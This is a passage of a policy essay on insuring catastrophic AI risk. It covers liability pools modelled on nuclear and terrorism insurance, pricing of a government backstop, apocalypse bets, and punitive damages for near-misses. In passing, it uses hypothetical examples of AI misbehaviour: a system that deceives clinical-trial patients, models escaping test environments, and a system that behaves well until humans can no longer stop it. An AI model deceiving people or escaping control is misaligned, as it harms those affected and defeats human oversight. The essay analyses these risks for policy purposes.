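The proposal raises no money before a disaster, so it depends on what the other developers can pay afterwards. Four rivals that split $70 billion evenly would owe $17.5 billion each. If one of them failed too, the other three would owe more. They could reduce this danger by forming a mutual, as many large American law firms have done. Collecting from foreign developers under a US law would also be difficult. And the rivals would owe nothing if a court found the first developer not liable.

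### How nuclear operators share their liability

Congress has already made one industry share its losses. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after private insurers refused to carry the full risk of nuclear power, and has since extended the law to 2065. The Act provides for harm to the public in three tiers:

1. Private insurers cover the first $500 million or so at each plant.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator pays a share for each of its reactors, whichever company caused the accident.
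3. The government deals with any loss above that.

Trout and colleagues put the second tier at about $13 billion, a figure that seems to predate a 2023 inflation adjustment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules now set the maximum at about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for roughly 95 reactors. Operators owe this money only after an accident, and no more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. Collecting all of it would take more than six years, so somebody would have to lend the money if victims needed it sooner.

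The Act sets aside no money for the third tier. It limits the industry's liability to the money in the first two tiers, and if the damage exceeds that amount, Congress must consider how to compensate the victims.

Trout and colleagues consider the system a success because it gave insurers the confidence to cover nuclear plants, kept operators responsible for a large part of the losses, and earned the government a modest profit from fees. The blogger aashishreddy adds that the second tier gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. But no American accident has been large enough to use up even the first tier, so the profit doesn't prove that the fees were high enough.

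The nuclear law would be hard to copy for AI. CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens at a known place, under a single regulator, and causes one local loss. A faulty AI model could harm people through thousands of businesses in many countries. Raising $15 billion from five AI developers would also require $3 billion from each, about 19 times what an operator owes for one reactor.

### How the government shares terrorism losses

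The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002, helps insurers rather than the companies that cause the harm. Under the version Congress passed in 2019, which runs through 2027, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the program covers. The government pays 80% of the losses above that, until the industry's insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

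The government doesn't charge insurers in advance for this promise, though it can recover money later through surcharges on insurance policies. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has weakened insurers' reasons to limit their risks. The same design would probably do more damage with AI, because developers decide how much to spend on safety and could spend less if their insurance were subsidized. Subsidizing terrorism insurance does little to make terrorists more dangerous.

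Britain's equivalent relies more on insurers' own money. After bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove reinsurers out of the London market, the government and insurers created Pool Re in 1993. Insurers pay premiums into the pool, and the government pays only if the pool runs out of money.

CSIS notes that the American program applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as acts of terrorism. It might therefore cover an attack that terrorists planned with an AI model's help, to the extent that victims' insurance policies covered the damage, but it would not cover an accident caused by a faulty model.

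### Proposals for an AI backstop

Several researchers have designed layered systems for AI. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes that frontier developers be required to buy private liability insurance, that the industry run a shared pool, and that the federal government reinsure the largest losses. Unlike the second nuclear tier, the pool would pay for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. Private insurers can often cover such losses themselves, so the pool would be more useful if it paid for losses above the insurers' limits, before the government starts paying. Otherwise, taxpayers might have to pay sooner after a disaster.

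CSIS prefers the order used for nuclear accidents, in which private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, a pool funded by the industry would cover losses into the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would pay above that. Congress would prepare the law now but wait for better data on AI losses before putting it into effect. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) recommends a yearly survey of insurers about AI, like the one on terrorism. The results could help set the size of each layer.

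The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. CSIS recommends specifying the kinds of failure that count, the minimum total loss, and the official who decides. Unlike a bond trigger, an official can judge an event that nobody foresaw. But the official may face political pressure to help victims even if the event doesn't meet the definition, or to avoid an expensive payment.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes instead that the government insure AI developers and charge them fees based on their risk. Every developer would have to join. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for opinions that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes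 honesty the best strategy even when nobody can check the answers.

Honest experts can still be wrong, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. A developer could also save far more by giving a dishonest answer that lowers its fee than it would earn for an honest one, unless the rewards were very large.

### Who would pay for a $100 billion disaster?

Suppose one developer's model causes $100 billion of damage, and a court holds the developer liable for all of it. The table shows one way to divide the loss into layers. The bond amount is near the top of Reti and Weil's later range, and the mutual is about the size CSIS suggests for an industry pool.

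| Part of the loss | Amount | Who pays | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | $0.5 billion | Insurers and reinsurers | Their capital |
| Second layer | $4.5 billion | Bond investors | Collateral that they have already paid in |
| Third layer | $25 billion | Five developers, $5 billion each | The mutual's fund and payments after the disaster |
| Fourth layer | $70 billion | The federal government | Borrowing |

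The private layers pay 30% of the loss, even though each is larger than anything available in late 2026. Who bears the other $70 billion depends on the law. Suppose the responsible developer has $30 billion left after paying its share of the mutual's losses. The next table is in billions of dollars.

| Rule for the last $70 billion | Responsible developer | Other four developers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
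| Liability stops at $30 billion, as under a nuclear-style cap | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The developer stays liable for everything | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| The other developers also share residual liability | 30 | 40 | 0 |

The last row looks best for taxpayers, but it requires $10 billion from each of the other four developers on top of the $5 billion they have already paid to the mutual. If they couldn't raise it, the government would probably pay part of their share. Alternatively, the government could pay victims at once and recover the money through a tax on AI developers. At $5 billion a year, recovering $70 billion would take 14 years, ignoring interest.

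All of this assumes that the developer is liable. If it won in court, none of the layers that cover its liability would have to pay, and victims would depend on their own insurance and government aid.

### What should a government charge?

Suppose a disaster that uses up the whole $70 billion layer has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $350 million a year. At the earlier price for fully funded cover, private investors would charge about $7.8 billion a year to insure this layer. A government could charge much less and still cover its expected loss, because it can borrow after the disaster instead of keeping $70 billion ready.

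Whether a fee of $350 million would be a subsidy depends on why private investors charge so much more. Part of the difference covers taxes and the difficulty of raising money after a disaster, costs that a government mostly avoids. But investors also want a higher return for bearing losses that come when the economy is weak, and taxpayers would bear the same risk. A fair fee therefore probably lies between the two figures. A government that charged nothing, as with terrorism insurance, would certainly be providing a subsidy.

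A government's fee is also much more sensitive to the probability of a disaster than the price of fully funded private cover is. If the annual chance of a loss rose from 0.1% to 2%, the government's expected loss on the $70 billion layer would rise from $70 million a year to $1.4 billion. If officials assumed 0.1% when the true figure was 2%, developers could pay a twentieth of what they should.

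A backstop has value even in years when nobody uses it, because developers and insurers would otherwise have to pay someone else to carry the risk or hold more capital themselves. CSIS is therefore too generous when it argues that its proposed backstop would never pay anything and would cost nothing if private insurers turn out to be able to cover AI.

Supporters of a backstop reply that governments would pay anyway. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to let disaster victims go without help or important industries collapse. Developers therefore already benefit from an unwritten guarantee and pay nothing for it. A written guarantee would let the government charge a fee and require better security or more openness in return. The government could also share summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which would help private insurers set prices.

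This argument supports helping victims more strongly than it supports protecting developers. If a government pays the victims and then takes everything the responsible developer has, the developer's shareholders gain nothing from the payment. If the law also limits the developer's liability, as the nuclear law does, shareholders keep money they would otherwise lose. A government could promise to pay victims without limiting the developer's liability.

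### Where governments stand in late 2026

The US government has rejected a limit on liability, but it hasn't taken a position on a backstop that would leave developers liable. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI labs wanted a liability exemption and shouldn't get one, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers liable for what they build. A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported a similar warning that the government would not act as a "liability shield".

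Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop. FedScoop reports that OpenAI earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS says the draft relies on licensed auditors to enforce its rules, and large developers would have to be audited every six months. The audits could give insurers better information, but they wouldn't raise money for victims. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, the competing proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon.

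China has done more to expand AI insurance through public policy. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. According to CSIS, the guidelines mainly aim to speed up adoption, so the reserves may do little for victims of a very large disaster.

In the United States, anyone harmed by an AI disaster too large for the developer and its insurers to cover would have to wait for Congress to act. After September 11, Congress took 14 months to create the federal terrorism insurance program.

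## What can insurance do about disasters too large to pay for?

A government can borrow to help the victims of a $100 billion disaster, but nobody could pay after one that killed most of humanity. Insurance can help with such a disaster only by making it less likely. Some researchers want to charge AI developers for the risk in advance, which would work more like a tax or a fine than insurance. Others argue that insuring smaller AI accidents would also prevent the largest ones. That is plausible only for disasters that share causes with common accidents.

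### Why a promise to pay becomes worthless

An insurance payout requires an insurer with money, a court that can make it pay, and someone alive to receive the payment. Human extinction would remove all three. A smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt the developer and its insurers. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If courts awarded $10 million per death, the damages would come to $10 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt long before damages reached that amount, so it would have no financial reason to care whether its system killed 100,000 people or a million.

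An insurer in the same position may charge far too little. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion promises to pay $1 trillion if a certain disaster happens, and the disaster has a 0.1% chance each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It could charge $50 million, a twentieth of the full expected loss, and still expect a profit. If the policy covered extinction, the insurer would never have to pay, so any premium would be profit.

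The developer might not object to a low premium that leaves out extreme risks, because victims would bear the unpaid losses. It could also show regulators the low premium as evidence that its models are safe. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) warns that, for this reason, premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also worked on the catastrophe bond proposal, recommends that insurers publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public officials watch the risks that premiums leave out.

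Governments have the same weakness. Trout notes that a government can justify charging for the risk of most disasters because it would later have to pay for the damage, but that this reason doesn't apply to extinction.

### Paying people before the disaster

In *Apocalypse Insurance and the Hardline Libertarian Take on AI*, Nate Soares suggests that developers immediately pay everyone whose life they put at risk, since nobody could collect after such a disaster. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. He compares the payments to charging a factory for the lead dust it puts in its neighbours' air. A developer that couldn't afford them would have to stop or find a safer method.

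One reader of the post estimated the cost using a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, a figure from forecasters with strong records. If the world is worth 20 years of its economic output, and developers pay for the risk in 77 equal yearly instalments, together they would owe about $100 billion a year, or about $12 for each person on Earth. If the chance were 10%, they would owe about $2.6 trillion a year.

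The main objection is that somebody has to choose the probability, and an official who chose 0.38% instead of 10% would lose no money if that were wrong, unlike an insurer that misprices a policy. Another reader warned that officials could abuse this power to punish activities they disliked.

Developers might also offer to pay with future profits, but a company that expected to own a tenth of a vastly richer world could promise a small part of that share without changing its behavior. Cash payments would avoid this problem.

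Despite its name, the proposal is closer to a tax than to insurance. It could still make developers more careful if the charge fell when they reduced the risk. By the reader's figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save the industry about $26 billion a year. Soares doesn't expect any government to adopt the idea and favours an international shutdown of AI development instead.

### A bet on the end of the world

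A market in bets could, in principle, supply the missing probability, but nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that the world will end. In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested reversing the order of payment, in what he called the Apocalypse Bet. Suppose one person expects money to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it to happen in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year until 2020. If the world has not ended by then, the first pays back two ounces a year until 2030.

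The economist Robin Hanson objected that the price of such bets would mostly reflect interest rates. In Yudkowsky's example, each ounce is repaid as two ounces after ten years, like a loan at about 7% interest. People might accept those terms because they expect the world to end, are impatient, or expect to die before repayment is due. Yudkowsky later agreed that the idea didn't work.

Yudkowsky did make one such bet. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that he gave Yudkowsky $100 in exchange for $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if the world hasn't ended. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation.

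An outsider can't learn much from the bet's terms about how likely the end of the world is, because the terms don't show how impatient the person who takes the $100 is. If that person values money 2% less for each year of delay out of impatience, the bet is attractive only if the chance that the world ends first is above about 35%. If impatience accounts for 4% a year, a chance of about 17% is enough.

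A person who is certain the world will end also has no reason to save for the repayment. The other side could demand collateral, but locking up the $100 would defeat the purpose of taking it.

### Damages for near-misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes relying on courts instead of markets. Courts sometimes order a defendant to pay punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation, usually because compensation alone wouldn't deter the conduct. Under Weil's proposal, courts would also award them after an AI accident that harmed a few people but could have been far worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, because afterward there might be no one left to compensate.

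Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each victim receives:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could compensate the victims, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- CP is this victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total for all victims.
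- EP measures how closely this type of injury is connected to the larger risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the larger risk, and 0.2 if they cut the larger risk by only 10%.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. Suppose 20 patients suffer $2 million of harm each, for a total of $40 million. The system deceived ten of them, which is a warning that it might deceive people about more dangerous things, so their EP is 1. The other ten received the wrong dose because of a simple error, which has less to do with a catastrophe, so their EP is 0.25. The average EP is 0.625. If the system also created a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, N is $1 billion.

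| Cause of the injury | Calculation | Punitive damages per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | $1 billion × 0.05 × 1.6 | $80 million |
| Wrong dose | $1 billion × 0.05 × 0.4 | $20 million |

The 20 awards add up to $1 billion, the full expected cost of the catastrophe. If the developer had prevented only the dosing errors, the ten deceived patients would have received $100 million each, for the same total. To pay less, the developer would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe or prevent every injury that could lead to a lawsuit.

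N can easily exceed what a developer could pay. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives an N of $80 billion, and a one-in-10,000 chance gives $8 trillion. The rule would therefore bankrupt a developer at risks far below those that many AI researchers worry about. At higher risks, making the system somewhat safer would not reduce what the developer actually paid.

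Courts would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts test whether the model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. Trout expects courts' estimates to vary widely and give developers a confusing signal, and developers might then see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

The legal obstacles are large too. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen, so legislatures would probably have to change the law. Trout adds that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. The deceived patients in the example would receive 40 times their compensation, but the Supreme Court has said that few ratios above single digits will be constitutional.

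An even more basic problem is that the developer pays nothing unless a smaller accident happens first. If the chance of that is only 10%, the developer in the example can expect to pay $100 million for a risk worth $1 billion. Courts could make up the difference by multiplying the damages by ten, but they would then need to estimate the chance of the smaller accident, which is also uncertain.

A developer could also focus on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges both problems. He wants courts to give EP a lot of weight so that developers gain little from preventing only the small accidents, but this can't help if no small accident reaches a court.

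### Do small and large disasters share causes?

Weil makes a simpler argument for ordinary insurance, which is that the precautions insurers want would also reduce the risk of disasters that no policy covers. Insurers want developers to protect their models from theft, keep them inside their test environments and monitor AI agents closely. His example is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which involved weakened safeguards and failed containment. Both could also be the first steps in a loss of control.

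Insuring small accidents can help prevent catastrophes only if both have a common cause, and if the cheapest way to prevent the accidents removes that cause instead of hiding its effects. The small accidents must also come first, and happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. Insurers must then reward the right precautions with lower premiums or make them a condition of cover.

Developers must also not respond to the extra safety by taking more risk. Suppose an insurer persuades a developer to halve the chance that a model escapes during a test. If the developer then runs four times as many tests, the expected number of escapes doubles.

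The argument fails for an AI system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Before then, the system wouldn't cause even minor losses, so its developer would have an excellent claims record and might even get a discount. The argument is also weak for a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. An insurer that pays when a chatbot falsely promises refunds would want it to make fewer mistakes, but a more accurate chatbot could give the terrorist better advice.

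Experience with pollution insurance suggests that covering small losses is a poor substitute for covering large ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, or reduced pollution only slightly. Insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to make companies more careful. One likely reason is that insurers work harder to prevent losses when they have more money at stake. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Most AI policies have limits well below that.

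### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard if two conditions hold. Customers must already be too careless without insurance, and insurers must do enough inspection, pricing and research to outweigh the carelessness that their cover encourages.

Trout thinks frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. Developers are racing one another, and they couldn't pay for the worst disasters. A company that funds safety research also bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefits. It is less clear whether insurers would meet the second condition.

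Most of the evidence that insurers can act as private regulators comes from older industries. The cases in the table come from Trout's 2025 article and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

| Industry | What insurers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Offered possible discounts to drivers who let insurers monitor them | These drivers became about 30% safer |
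| Car manufacturing | Paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags | Deaths per mile fell 90% over the 20th century |
| Workplaces | Sent inspectors and engineers after employers became liable for injuries | Injury rates fell by half from 1926 to 1945 |
| Nuclear power | Inspected plants and based premiums partly on the results | Serious safety incidents fell by more than 90% |

The first result is the most convincing, because the researchers separated the effect of monitoring from the tendency of careful drivers to volunteer for it. In the other three cases, governments also introduced safety rules and technology improved, so nobody knows how much insurers contributed. Trout also cites a study that found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

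Trout reports that nuclear insurers priced the risk of a serious incident roughly correctly in the 1970s. They expected one about every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every 200 years.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think cyber insurance is a better guide to AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they write that the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in 2012 to help that market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security.

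Cyber insurers lacked data because most companies didn't have to report attacks. Insurers' questionnaires might ask whether a company used encryption but couldn't show whether the company used it properly. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. A thorough inspection might have fixed this, but customers could choose an insurer that asked fewer questions.

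Insurers also found cheaper ways to reduce claims than preventing attacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how the lawyers whom insurers provide after an attack sometimes keep investigators' findings out of the records, so that people who sue can't use them. This can save the insurer money, but it also keeps it from learning which safeguards failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, and want governments to require companies to test their systems and report accidents.

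Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved since the ransomware losses, through continuous scanning and broad agreement on basic protections. Even crude premiums can discourage some risk. A developer that pays 1% of its revenue regardless of its safety record saves nothing on premiums by improving its safeguards, but it pays more as it expands. Trout accepts that AI's rapid change is a difficulty, and that insurers may hire lawyers instead of reducing harm unless laws require more openness and make liability clearer.

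The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of insurance, so they disagree less than they seem to. Cyber insurers compete to sell fairly small policies to thousands of customers, while nuclear insurers cover a few dozen plants and could lose a great deal on any one of them. AI insurance in late 2026 looks much more like cyber insurance, so Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction fits it better. Trout's hopes depend mainly on a specialized insurer, preferably a mutual that developers own, and no such insurer exists yet.

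Even a specialized insurer would have little financial reason to prevent extinction in particular. If its policy limit were $500 million, it would lose $500 million in an accident that caused $1 billion of damage, and no more in a disaster that killed everyone. It would pay for precautions against the accident, but those would reduce the risk of extinction only if the two had the same causes.
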